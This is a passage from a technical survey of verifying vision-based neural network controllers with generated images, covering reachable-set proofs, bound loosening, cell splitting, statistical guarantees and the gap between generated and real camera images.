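The table of successors allows any latents for each image, whatever they were for the image before. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, build the same freedom into their definition of the reachable set. Leaving out their allowance for errors in the generator, it is

Sₜ₊₁ = { f(s, C(g(s, z))) : s in Sₜ, z in Z }

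where f gives the vehicle's motion and Z is the full range of the latents. Each step starts from every state reached so far and applies every latent again.

A proof of safety under this definition also covers light that stays constant or changes slowly, as from noon to dusk, because the permitted sequences of latents include constant and gradually changing ones. An engineer does not have to predict how fast the light will change, provided that the latents represent light. The taxiing latents mainly represent the painted dashes, so the taxiing proof covers dashes and gaps in any order, although a real aircraft always meets them in a regular pattern.

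The same freedom can produce false alarms. Consider a braking car that approaches an obstacle 60 m away at 20 m/s, and suppose that its network makes two errors. When the sun is low, it fails to see the obstacle from more than 30 m away. When the sun is high, it fails to see it from closer than 30 m. With the constants given in the introduction, and full braking whenever the network sees the obstacle, the outcomes are:

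| Sun | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | The car slows to 15.7 m/s without braking by the 30 m mark, then brakes and stops 14 m short |
| High throughout | The car brakes at once and stops 35 m short |
| Low until 30 m, then high | The car never brakes and hits the obstacle at 9.8 m/s |

The car is safe whether the sun stays at the horizon or high in the sky, but a verifier that lets the sun's altitude change freely will correctly report that the surrogate system can crash. The crash requires the sun to rise from the horizon to high in the sky during the approach. The sun can't rise that quickly, although a cloud or a tunnel exit can change the light that fast.

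In their proofs for the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues allow such jumps at each of the 238 steps in a run, so a cell that fails might pass under a more realistic rule.

One remedy is to divide the latent's range and analyse each part separately. If an engineer split the sun's altitude into 90 one-degree intervals, each analysis would let the sun move by at most one degree, which is still far more than it moves in 12 seconds. Checking all 10,000 cells of the braking system this way would take 900,000 analyses, but many would be unnecessary because a cell that passes with the full range of altitudes needs no further check.

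Another remedy is to add the latent to the vehicle's state and limit how far it can change in one step. This can describe a cloud's shadow that grows gradually, or dashes that pass at a known speed. However, each added variable multiplies the number of cells. If the two taxiing latents were each divided into ten parts, the grid would grow from 16,384 cells to about 1.6 million.

### Searching the joined network for failures

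The joined network can also be used for falsification. A program picks a starting state and latents, generates the image, applies the controller's command and repeats this for a whole run. Because the program follows single states and over-approximates nothing, any failure it finds is definitely a failure of the surrogate system.

Akinwande and colleagues begin their analysis of the braking car by searching each cell for crashes, so that the verifier can skip cells where a crash is known to be possible. They try 5,000 combinations of starting state and latents per cell and use more precise arithmetic to repeat any run that ends in a crash. If a crash is found, they mark the whole cell as falsified, although some of its states may be safe. In the greyscale version of the system, they found crashes from 3,464 of the 10,000 cells.

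Most of these crashes can't be used to judge the camera network, because about 3,300 of the cells contain states from which the car hits the obstacle even under full braking, according to the stopping-distance formula. In the other 150 or so, a misread image or a weak braking command could have caused the crash, so an engineer looking for vision failures would do well to start there.

A failure may also depend on flickering light. Keeping the latents fixed during each run rules out such failures and makes the search much smaller. For the taxiing aircraft, a run with fixed latents depends on only four numbers. A run of 16 images depends on 34 numbers if the latents can change with each image, and on the starting state and 2,048 pixel changes if every image has pixel noise.

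The two kinds of search find different weaknesses:

| | Noise search in X-Plane | Search over states and latents |
|---|---|---|
| What it varies | 128 pixel values in each image, within δ | The starting state and the latents |
| Images | Simulator images with added noise | Images drawn by the generator |
| What a failure provides | A sequence of noise patterns that drives the aircraft off the runway | A starting state and a series of views that lead to failure |
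| How to interpret it | Reconstruct camera frames and look for a pattern | Look at the generated views, or read off the condition if the latent has a physical meaning |
| What could be wrong | The noise may never occur outside an attack | The generator may have drawn an impossible view |

If the latent variables were physical quantities, a failure would come with a description such as "sun at 4°, obstacle 35 m away". A tester could then reproduce that scene in the original simulator and check whether the car fails there too.

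Unlike the noise search in X-Plane, this search covers the same states and latents as the proof, so a verifier can check the cells where the search finds no failure. The verifier either verifies each of these cells or leaves it unresolved.

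## How far do these proofs scale?

The taxiing proof covers two state variables and an image of 128 numbers. Larger systems take more computing, and the verifier's bounds on them also loosen with every step of the closed loop, until the bounds include a crash that cannot happen. Much of the recent work is aimed at slowing this loosening.

### How bounds grow

The cell-based taxiing proof overestimates the possibilities in two ways, which Cai and colleagues call one-step error and multi-step error. One-step error arises within a single control step, when the verifier bounds the command without recording which state it belongs to.

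Suppose a vehicle is between 1 and 2 m from a line, and the controller halves this distance, x, at each step. The command is u = −0.5x, so the new position x + u is 0.5x, which lies between 0.5 and 1 m. A verifier that bounds the command separately from the position computes a range of −1 to −0.5 m for u. It then has to allow for a vehicle at 1 m receiving the command meant for one at 2 m, so its range for the new position is 0 to 1.5 m.

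| Step | True range of x | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 m | 1 to 2 m |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 m | 0 to 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 m | −0.75 to 1.5 m |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 m | −1.5 to 1.9 m |

The true range halves with each step, while the computed range grows by 50%. After three steps, the bounds include positions up to 1.5 m beyond a line the vehicle never crosses.

Multi-step error comes from rounding the result of each step outwards to whole cells. For example, suppose a vehicle is 5 to 6 m from a wall and moves 10 cm closer in each step, on a grid of 1 m cells. After one step it is 4.9 to 5.9 m away, which overlaps the cell from 4 to 5 m, so the next step must start from 4 to 6 m. After five steps the computed range reaches the wall, although the vehicle is still at least 4.5 m away. The smaller the movement per step, the larger this error is relative to the real motion.

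### Composition and unrolling

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues compose the equations of motion with the generator and the controller, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. In the line example, it would bound 0.5x rather than treat x and u as independent.

The simplest method adds the equations of motion to the network as a last layer. This failed for the taxiing aircraft because α,β-CROWN's first rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90°, where the tangent in the heading equation is infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, a program that follows a set of inputs exactly through a ReLU network by splitting the set wherever a ReLU changes slope. The pieces, called star sets, record how each output depends on the inputs. Straight lines with an added error margin then replace the sine and the tangent.

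Unrolling reduces multi-step error by joining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion end to end and rounding to cells only after the last copy. Each copy needs its own latents because the view can change between images, so the two-step taxiing network has six inputs instead of four. The method also computes the one-step result from the same starting cells, because a proof that covered only every second image could miss an excursion in between.

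| Method for the taxiing aircraft | Cells reached from one cell after 2 s | Cells in the final set | Final set reached after | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on the command | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The final set from the older method is 175% larger than the one from two-step unrolling, and this loss of precision can make a proof fail. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the older method could no longer rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway after 15 seconds, while both newer methods proved that it stays on. But unrolling a second step made the computation take 77 times as long.

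The braking car was a harder test because its networks are too large for exact analysis and contain more than ReLUs. But its equations of motion are linear, so Cai and colleagues could add them as a layer and use α,β-CROWN. They divided distance and speed into 100 intervals each and ran simulations from all 10,000 cells to find crashes. The table shows how many cells they proved safe at each degree of unrolling.

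| Controller | Crash found | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Open after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 images a second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 images a second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 images a second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 images a second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

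At 20 images a second, the one-step method proved nothing, even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s, which would stop within 3 cm without braking. As in the example with the wall, the cause is rounding. The car moves at most 1.5 cm in a step, but rounding lets it advance a whole 60 cm cell each time.

Reducing the image frequency helps the proof because the car moves further between roundings, but it also makes the controller slightly less safe. There are 4.4% more crash cells at 5 images a second than at 20.

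The transformer, a type of network built around attention layers, takes colour images with 24 times as many numbers as the taxiing images. Three-step unrolling at 10 images a second took 3,609 hours for the transformer and 374 hours for the convolutional controller.

### Splitting cells where it helps

A verifier can also tighten its bounds by splitting cells, but halving a four-variable cell along every variable produces 16 new cells. Geng and colleagues split cells along one variable at a time, chosen according to why the cell is unresolved. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no bound can settle it as a whole. A loose cell contains only one kind, but its bounds are too wide to show which.

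They first simulate 1,000 runs and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin between the sampled starts. If the predicted margin changes sign inside an unresolved cell, they treat the cell as mixed and cut it along the variable that changes the margin most. They treat any other unresolved cell as loose. For each variable d they imagine cutting the cell in half, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the controller's actions:

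S(d) = Σₜ |C(g(sₜ)) − C(g(s′ₜ))|

Here sₜ and s′ₜ are the states of the two runs at step t, g is the world model that draws the image, and C is the controller. They then cut along the variable with the highest score. The simulations only guide the cutting, and every verdict still comes from the verifier, so a poor prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

The score covers the whole run because some variables affect the images only later. In CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, a single image doesn't show the cart's velocity, but the velocity determines where the cart appears in the next images. A rule based only on the safety margin used velocity for 6% of its cuts, compared with 34% for the action-guided rule, and left 63% of the starting set unresolved.

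The table shows the share of the starting set that remained unresolved after 400 seconds on a CPU for two variables, or 800 seconds for four.

| System | State variables | Uniform grid | Guided order, every variable halved | Action-guided cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 0.94% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 22.68% | 20.44% | 4.31% |
| CartPole | 4 | 27.46% | 21.88% | 8.18% |
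| Braking car | 4 | 87.21% | 80.55% | 55.55% |

The method helped most with four variables. On the pendulum, the margin-based rule did equally well. The braking car's set was small, with distances of 6 to 8 m, speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s, and narrow ranges for two brake constants, yet more than half of it was still unresolved. The proofs also cover only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for the cart and 2 seconds for the car.

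Geng and colleagues also measured where the looseness comes from. For each box of starting states, they compared the verifier's reachable set with the spread of 4,096 simulated runs, which they treated as the truth, and with a set computed from nearly exact ranges for the controller's actions. In that second set, only the equations of motion added looseness. For example, if the simulated runs had a width of 1, the set with nearly exact actions 1.5 and the verifier's set 3, the networks would account for 1.5 of the 2 units of excess width, or 75%.

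The actual share was 67% to 78% on average, depending on the system. It rose from 36–62% for boxes 1% as wide as the starting set to 83–96% for boxes 10% as wide. Geng and colleagues attribute this share to vision, but it covers the world model and the controller together, so it does not show how much each contributes. It explains why improving only the treatment of the equations of motion would not be enough for large cells.

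A tighter verifier is an alternative to smaller cells, but it can take too long. For the braking car, the standard tool took about 2 seconds per box and bounded the safety margin to within 0.62. A tighter one bounded it to within 0.23 but took 98 seconds, enough time for the standard tool to check about 50 smaller boxes. The fastest tool, which passes only each unit's lowest and highest values from layer to layer, certified no part of the CartPole or pendulum sets in the time allowed.

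### Forward from the start and backward from the crash

Akinwande and colleagues returned to the braking car at 20 images a second, where three-step unrolling had left 38.7% of the cells open. They apply several analyses to each cell, starting with the cheapest:

1. *Falsification* searches the cell for crashes, as described in the previous section. A crash settles the cell.
2. *Forward analysis* bounds distance and speed one step at a time. The cell passes if the highest possible speed falls to zero before the lowest possible distance does. If it fails, the program adjusts the lines that enclose each ReLU and splits the cell into as many as 36 pieces, or 144 for three of the greyscale cells. All the pieces must pass.
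3. *Symbolic analysis* unrolls several steps and bounds them together, building on the method of Cai and colleagues.
4. *Backward analysis* starts from the crash and computes which earlier states could lead to it.

With backward analysis, the forward bounds don't have to cover the car's motion until it stops. As a simplified example, suppose forward analysis shows that the car is at least 12 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 7 m/s. In this model the car slows by 2.53 m/s² even without a braking command, so it stops within about 10 m. No state within these bounds can lead to a crash, so the program can end the analysis there, before the forward bounds grow any further.

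The table shows how many cells each analysis decided. The colour version uses the world model with the sun's altitude as its latent.

| | Greyscale images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified by search | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified after adjusting bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
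| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

For greyscale images, the procedure verified 6,536 cells and left none unresolved. Backward analysis accounted for most of this result, while unrolling, the main advance of the earlier paper, settled only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why unrolling contributed so little. It ran only on cells that forward analysis had failed to settle, so the result doesn't show that it would perform badly as a first step.

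The computing time was spread very unevenly across the grid. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe took less than 10 GPU-hours, and nearly all the remaining time went to the cells they had left open. The first 80% of the grid took about 160 hours, and the last 20% took about 880.

On colour images, the procedure had settled 82% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours. It had not tried 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so the 82% reflects how long the procedure had run more than the limit of the method. If the remaining cells take as much computing time as they did in greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues expect a total of about 3,600 GPU-hours.

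They made the colour problem easier in two ways. The original image generator for this version produced a verification problem too large for the memory of an H100 GPU, so they replaced it with their much smaller world model. They also replaced the attention-based network that reads the distance with a convolutional one, because attention layers multiply numbers from different parts of the image together and verifiers cannot efficiently bound these products. The table compares the results of three versions of the distance network on the same part of the grid, each after about 10 GPU-hours.

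| Distance network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

At a similar size, attention roughly halved the number of cells verified. The original network needed about one GPU-hour per cell, twelve times as long as the convolutional one, but it was more than twice as accurate. An engineer who chose the network that is easiest to verify would get a stronger proof, but the car would judge distances less accurately.

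The word "proof" also needs a small qualification, because the program computes its bounds with 32-bit numbers and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for every rounding error in that calculation.

### A guarantee for most starting states

Grids become impractical as state variables accumulate. Ma and colleagues avoid them by checking randomly drawn starting states. From each start, α,β-CROWN bounds all the states that the vehicle can reach within K steps, for every permitted sequence of latents. A statistical bound then extends the result to the starts that they did not draw. If V of N starts pass, the share of all starts that are safe is at least

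V/N − √(ln(2/q) / 2N)

where q is the permitted chance that the statement is wrong. The bound works for any distribution of starting states, known or unknown, provided that the N starts are independent draws from it.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and q = 0.05, which makes the square root 0.030. If 1,900 starts passed, at least 92% of all starts would be safe, with 95% confidence. The parts of this statement have different strengths:

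| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| From each of the 1,900 starts, the surrogate vehicle stays safe for K steps, whatever the latents do | Proved |
| At least 92% of starts from the same distribution are safe in this sense | True unless the draw was unlucky, which has a chance of at most 5% |
| A particular start outside the sample is safe | Not established |
| The vehicle is safe after step K | Not established |
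| The same holds with a real camera | Depends on an assumption about how closely the generator can match every camera image |

The approach is called "semi-probabilistic" because it uses statistics for the starting states but assumes the worst case for the image latents. Ma and colleagues justify this by arguing that engineers can often sample realistic starting positions but have no good way to sample every kind of light and scenery.

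Even if all 2,000 starts passed, this formula would guarantee at most 97%. Reaching 99.9% would take about 1.8 million starts with no failures. The formula is conservative in this case, since the standard bound that applied to the 400 failure-free taxiing runs gives 99.85% when all 2,000 starts pass. But 99.85% still allows three unsafe starts in every 2,000, and the method doesn't show where they are. The grid proof for the taxiing aircraft shows which cells are unresolved, so an engineer could forbid the aircraft to start there.

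In return, the number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables. One test system, a simulated drone, has an image generator that takes seven numbers for position and orientation. A grid that divided each of these into 128 steps would have about 560 trillion cells. Even with sampling, however, the bounds from each starting state still loosen with each time step.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

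A controller may be safe and yet so irregular that no verifier can show it. Ma and colleagues therefore include the verifier's bounds in training. They start with a controller that already works and add a safety loss:

(|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (K − 1)

For a vehicle following a lane, the bounds enclose its distance from the lane's centre over K steps. If the bounds are −1.5 and 2.5 m after 11 steps, the loss is 0.4. Training can lower the loss by improving the steering or by changing the network so that the verifier computes tighter bounds, and both make a proof more likely. A second loss term keeps the controller close to its original performance.

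Each round of training mixes random starting states with stored difficult ones, where the bounds grow fastest. The number of steps K increases during training because bounds over a long run are too loose at first to guide it usefully.

Ma and colleagues compared their controllers with those produced by three existing methods for training safe controllers. The tests covered aircraft taxiing, lane following in CARLA, a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, and the drone. Their controllers had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety, and their drone controller also performed best in ordinary simulated flights. One of the existing methods could not train a drone controller because it requires a proof over every possible input image.

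These guarantees apply to the retrained controllers, so the method is of little use for assessing an existing network without changing it. The generators were also small. They produced images of 8 × 16 pixels for the three lane- and runway-following tasks, and in an earlier version of the work by Ma and colleagues, the generator was a reduced copy of a larger one, as in the original taxiing proof.

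### One pass through a network, or hundreds

Proofs about a single pass through a network have advanced much further than proofs about whole runs. The taxiing generator and controller, joined into one network with about 200,000 parameters, are now a standard problem in the yearly verification competition. The problem consists of 60 questions about whether the network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula over a small region of states and latents. If it does, an analysis of the closed loop can use the formula and the margin in place of the network. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, nine of the twelve programs listed for this problem settled all 60 questions, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

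The competition's image generators for the braking car are larger, with up to 68 million parameters including the network that checks the distance. The best programs settled 20 of 21 questions about them. But each question involves one image and a small range of inputs. A braking run in the proofs by Akinwande and colleagues has up to 238 steps, and the uncertainty from each step carries over into the next.

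The closed-loop results cover systems of roughly these sizes:

| System | Numbers in each image | State variables | Latents | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 128 | 2 | 2 | Proof over a grid |
| Braking car, greyscale | 1,024 | 2 | 4 | Every cell verified or falsified |
| Braking car, colour | 3,072 | 2 | 1 | 82% of cells verified or falsified |
| CartPole | 9,216 | 4 | 0 | 92% of the starting set settled, for 0.4 seconds |
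| Drone | 4,096 | 7 | 10 | Statistical guarantee over starting states |

Controllers in practical use have much larger inputs and networks. The taxiing aircraft's own camera frame has 216,000 numbers before preprocessing reduces it to 128. A standard high-definition colour frame has 6.2 million, about 2,000 times as many as the colour images of the braking car, and a self-driving car uses several cameras. OpenVLA, one of the robot-arm models whose success rate collapsed under changed lighting, has about 7 billion parameters, some 4,000 times as many as the attention network that took a GPU-hour per cell. A network that keeps information from earlier images is even harder to verify, because that information becomes part of the state.

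Shrinking the image, as the taxiing controller does, reduces the first of these gaps, but nothing similar removes state variables that affect safety. The braking car's obstacle never moves. If it were a moving car, its speed would be a third variable, and dividing each variable into 100 steps would give a million cells. At the greyscale proof's average of about six GPU-minutes per cell, they would take 104,000 GPU-hours. A fourth variable, such as the grip of the road, would raise that to 10 million. Larger cells in the easy regions would save much of this time, but in the four-variable braking results, much remained unresolved even over a small range of starting states.

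## Does a proof about generated images hold for a real camera?

The proofs so far cover every image the generator can produce, but no others. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that no formal result connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. For the taxiing aircraft and the braking car, that camera is itself part of a simulator. An engineer who wants to rely on such a proof has to close two gaps, one between the generator and the simulator and one between the simulator and a physical camera. Most measurements so far concern the first gap.

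The main danger is a real image that the generator can't draw.

### The nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues measure what their generator leaves out with a recall metric. For each of their 10,000 recorded images oᵢ, taken at state sᵢ, they compute the distance to the closest image that the generator G can draw at the same state:

dᵢ = smallest value of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖ over all latents z

The state stays fixed, so a matching image that the generator produces for a different position doesn't count. Verification software computes dᵢ, so it is the true minimum to within a small tolerance, not just the best match a search found. The recall at distance r is the share of recorded images with dᵢ no larger than r. If five images had distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the recall would be 60% at 0.2 and 80% at 0.5.

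Katz and colleagues compared two small generators, one trained to copy a larger generator and the other trained directly against the discriminator. The copy's distances were smaller and more tightly grouped. Its worst match, in a state near the limit of the training range, had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The other generator's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash. The metric therefore reflected the mode collapse that was also visible in the pictures.

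A good recall curve is still weak evidence about a real camera. The copied generator learned from a larger one that had trained on the same 10,000 images, so the test does not show how well it generates views that nobody recorded. The Euclidean distance also does not show how the error is spread across the image. A distance of 1 could mean that one value changed from black to white, or that all 128 values are off by 0.088, about three times the noise level that drove the aircraft off the runway. If every recorded image shows a dry runway, a generator can also achieve perfect recall without being able to generate images with puddles.

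Even when recall is high, many runs contain uncovered images. If 99% of camera images lie within the chosen distance and misses occur independently, about a third of 40-image runs would contain at least one uncovered image.

### Pixel error and structural similarity

Akinwande and colleagues tested several generators on frames they had held out when training their own models. They used two common measures. Root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical error per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns of light and dark within small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

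| System | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large GAN, retrained | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small copied GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
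| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models did better than the GANs throughout, and the differences were largest in SSIM on the braking images. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the braking GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. Even the best braking model has a typical error of about 30 brightness steps out of 255.

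These figures differ from recall because each GAN generated only one image per frame, with its latents at the centre of their range, whereas recall is based on a search for the best latents. A GAN could score badly here and still be able to generate a close match.

The comparison also favours different models on different systems. For braking, it favours the colour world model, which received each frame's sun altitude and had trained on other runs from the same collection. The braking GANs came from an earlier project that did not publish its training data. On the taxiing images, it favours the small GAN, which had learned from a generator trained on all the images, including the test frames. The small GAN still did worse than the world models.

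### Why a good picture can produce the wrong command

Suppose a distant obstacle covers 4 of the 1,024 pixels in a greyscale braking image and differs from the road by 0.5 in brightness. A generator that omits the obstacle but draws everything else perfectly has an RMSE of 0.031, far lower than any braking model in the table. But a proof based on its images would be about a car on an empty road. Another generator might have a high RMSE because it draws the sky badly, yet the controller could still give the correct braking command for every image.

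Geng and colleagues therefore also measure the error in the controller's action and the gap between the paths driven with real and generated images. The table compares their world model with and without the training term that penalises wrong actions. The image error is the mean squared error, and the path gap is the average difference as a share of each state variable's range.

| System | Penalty for wrong actions | Image error | Action error | Path gap |
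|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | no | 0.0019 | 0.038 | 0.46% |
| CartPole | yes | 0.0019 | 0.014 | 0.80% |
| Car climbing a hill | no | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
| Car climbing a hill | yes | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | no | 0.0008 | 0.018 | 0.12% |
| Pendulum | yes | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.08% |
| Braking car | no | 0.0077 | 0.026 | 5.28% |
| Braking car | yes | 0.0080 | 0.025 | 4.45% |

On the hill-climbing car, the version with the penalty produced slightly worse pictures, but its action error was 93% lower and its path almost matched the real one. Without the penalty, the average action error was an eighth of the controller's full range, even though the pictures were accurate.

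Action error is also an incomplete measure, since on CartPole it fell by almost two-thirds while the path gap grew slightly. The path gap is closest to what a proof needs, but these figures are averages over 20 starting states, and a safety proof depends on the worst case. The braking-car comparison used recorded frames instead of a live camera, with the frame nearest in distance serving as the "real" image at each step.

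Katz and colleagues made a similar check before their proof by running the taxiing controller from nine starting positions, once with simulator images and once with generated ones. The paths looked alike, and all stayed on the runway.

### Pixel noise as a safety margin

A bound on pixel noise can make up for a generator's mistakes. Suppose that, for every state and every condition, the real image differs from some generated image of that state by at most r in any pixel. If a verifier covers all generated images plus all noise up to r, it also covers every real image. Ma and colleagues prove that the resulting reachable set then contains every state that the real vehicle can reach. The proof goes step by step:

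1. The real vehicle and the surrogate start from the same state.
2. Suppose the verifier's set contains the vehicle's real state s at some step. The real image taken at s is within r of an image that the generator can draw at s, so the verifier has included it.
3. The verifier's range of commands therefore contains the real command, and its next set contains the vehicle's next state.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers the whole run. The argument requires known equations of motion but no assumption about how likely any condition is.

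The bound r is hard to find. Ma and colleagues assume that it exists but report no measured value. They argue that, in practice, obtaining one requires enough training images and a sufficiently expressive generator. For their one-tenth-scale car, which used a physical camera, they collected 400 images in the miniature city, labelled the car's state in each by hand, and used them to adjust a generator trained on 20,000 simulated images. Any labelling error adds to the gap between real and generated images, because it matches a real image with generated images of the wrong state.

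A large margin r can make the proof impossible. In the noise search, noise of 0.028 was enough to push the taxiing aircraft off the runway from at least one starting state. The best taxiing world model has a typical RMSE of 0.032, and an image's largest pixel error is never smaller than its RMSE. With the latents held at the centre of their range, r would therefore have to be at least 0.032 to cover all the test frames. Better latents might reduce it, and the two experiments used different steering laws and aircraft models. Even so, this controller may not keep the aircraft on the runway under the margin needed to cover its generator's error.

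Resistance to pixel noise helps with proofs about changes in the scene, because a more robust controller can tolerate a less accurate generator. However, training for this resistance made several image networks perform worse in fog.

The margin also makes verification harder. In addition to the joined network's four inputs, each taxiing image adds 128 noise values that can vary independently.

An engineer could instead put the margin on the steering command. If the command for a real image is always within e degrees of the command for some generated image of the same state, the verifier can widen its steering bounds by e and apply the same three steps. In the earlier single-cell example, the steering angle lay between −4.5° and −3.0°, and the heading one second later lay between 0.2° and 2.2°. With e = 0.5°, the heading range widens to −0.3° to 2.7°. Pixel errors that don't affect steering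 don't increase this margin, but an engineer has to measure it again for each new controller.

### A statistical bound on the gap

Nobody can photograph every state in every condition, so measurements alone can't establish either margin with certainty. Conformal prediction turns a limited number of measurements into a bound with a stated probability. It is simplest for a surrogate without latents, which follows only one path from each start:

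1. Draw 99 starting states at random, and run both the real system and the surrogate from each.
2. For each pair of runs, record the largest distance between the two paths.
3. Sort the 99 distances and take the 95th smallest as the bound.

For a new start drawn in the same way, the gap stays within this bound with at least 95% probability, because it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound. If the bound is 0.6 m and a verifier proves that the surrogate aircraft never goes more than 9.4 m from the centreline, the real aircraft stays within 10 m with at least 95% probability. A 99.9% guarantee would require at least 999 pairs of runs.

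*Bridging Dimensions* (2023) uses this method to link a system with high-dimensional inputs to a low-dimensional one. It bounds either the distance between the two systems' paths or the largest difference between the two controllers' actions at the same moment. The path bound can be added to the finished reachable set, but the action bound has to be included in every step, where the equations of motion may amplify it.

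The method also works without generated images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the perception error (the difference between the estimated state and the true one) and uses that bound in a closed-loop analysis. The bound has to hold for every image in a run. If a run has 20 images and the total chance of failure is limited to 5%, the simplest approach allows a 0.25% chance per image, which requires at least 399 calibration runs and gives loose bounds. Researchers have tightened them by weighting the time steps differently.

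Geng and colleagues plan to add such a bound on the path gap to their world model but have not yet done so.

### A new season or a new skid mark

The 95% figure assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the 99 calibration runs, meaning that any order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Random starting positions are not enough to ensure this. If all the calibration runs took place on one summer afternoon, they started from many positions but under nearly the same conditions, including the same sun and the same skid marks.

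In winter, or after a heavy landing has left new rubber across the centreline, the next run no longer comes from the same distribution as the summer runs. The gap may then exceed 0.6 m much more often than one time in twenty, and the calculation would not show this. More summer runs would make the bound more precise for summer but would not help in winter.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for such changes. In one experiment, a simulated agent moved towards a target whose position it could only estimate. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles, collected 200 estimates from each, and worked out a range for the probability of each possible estimate. A program then used these ranges to calculate the system's lowest possible success rate. For a new environment, they collected 1,000 more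 runs and computed how confident one can be that the new probabilities fall within the old ranges.

In four unchanged environments, the confidence was between 65% and 78%, and every run succeeded. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, the confidence was zero, and success rates ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%, all below the 58% minimum from the original analysis. The check therefore rejected the original guarantee in every environment where it no longer held.

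The test used only large shifts, because Peper and colleagues could not tell whether the original guarantee still held under smaller ones. The confidence is also a median over the tiles, so trouble confined to a few places, such as TaxiNet's difficulties at the runway intersection, could go unnoticed. The test used artificial errors in the estimates rather than changed camera images. With 1,000 runs from the new environment, an engineer could also simply count the failures.

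### Do failures in a generated world recur in reality?

A failure found with generated images may come from a mistake in the generator. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ward and colleagues on this point, but that paper uses a world model as an alarm while a robot is working. It does not test whether such failures also occur in real systems.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) provides better evidence. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as the arms move, then compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of a controller and five tasks. Ranking the controllers by their predicted success rates was accurate, although the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

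The team also changed the scenes by adding a soft toy, an unfamiliar object to pick up, or a coloured cloth behind the objects. For one controller, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The team then edited hazards into the scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos, and reproduced examples of it on real robots. These examples show that failures in generated videos can also happen on real robots, but not how often they do.

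Other world models have been much less reliable. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them with a conventional robot simulator. They looked for small changes in an object's position, angle or size that sharply reduced a controller's success in the simulator, then checked whether the world models predicted the same drop. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the drop. Turning a bottle by a further 20° cut one controller's success from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

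The choice of test cases explains part of this result. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of scenes with large drops, so an inaccurate model would probably predict smaller ones. But a second set of simulator runs reproduced the drops almost exactly, so chance does not explain the difference. A surrogate that understates the effect of a scene change is dangerous in a safety proof because it can make an unsafe controller look safe.

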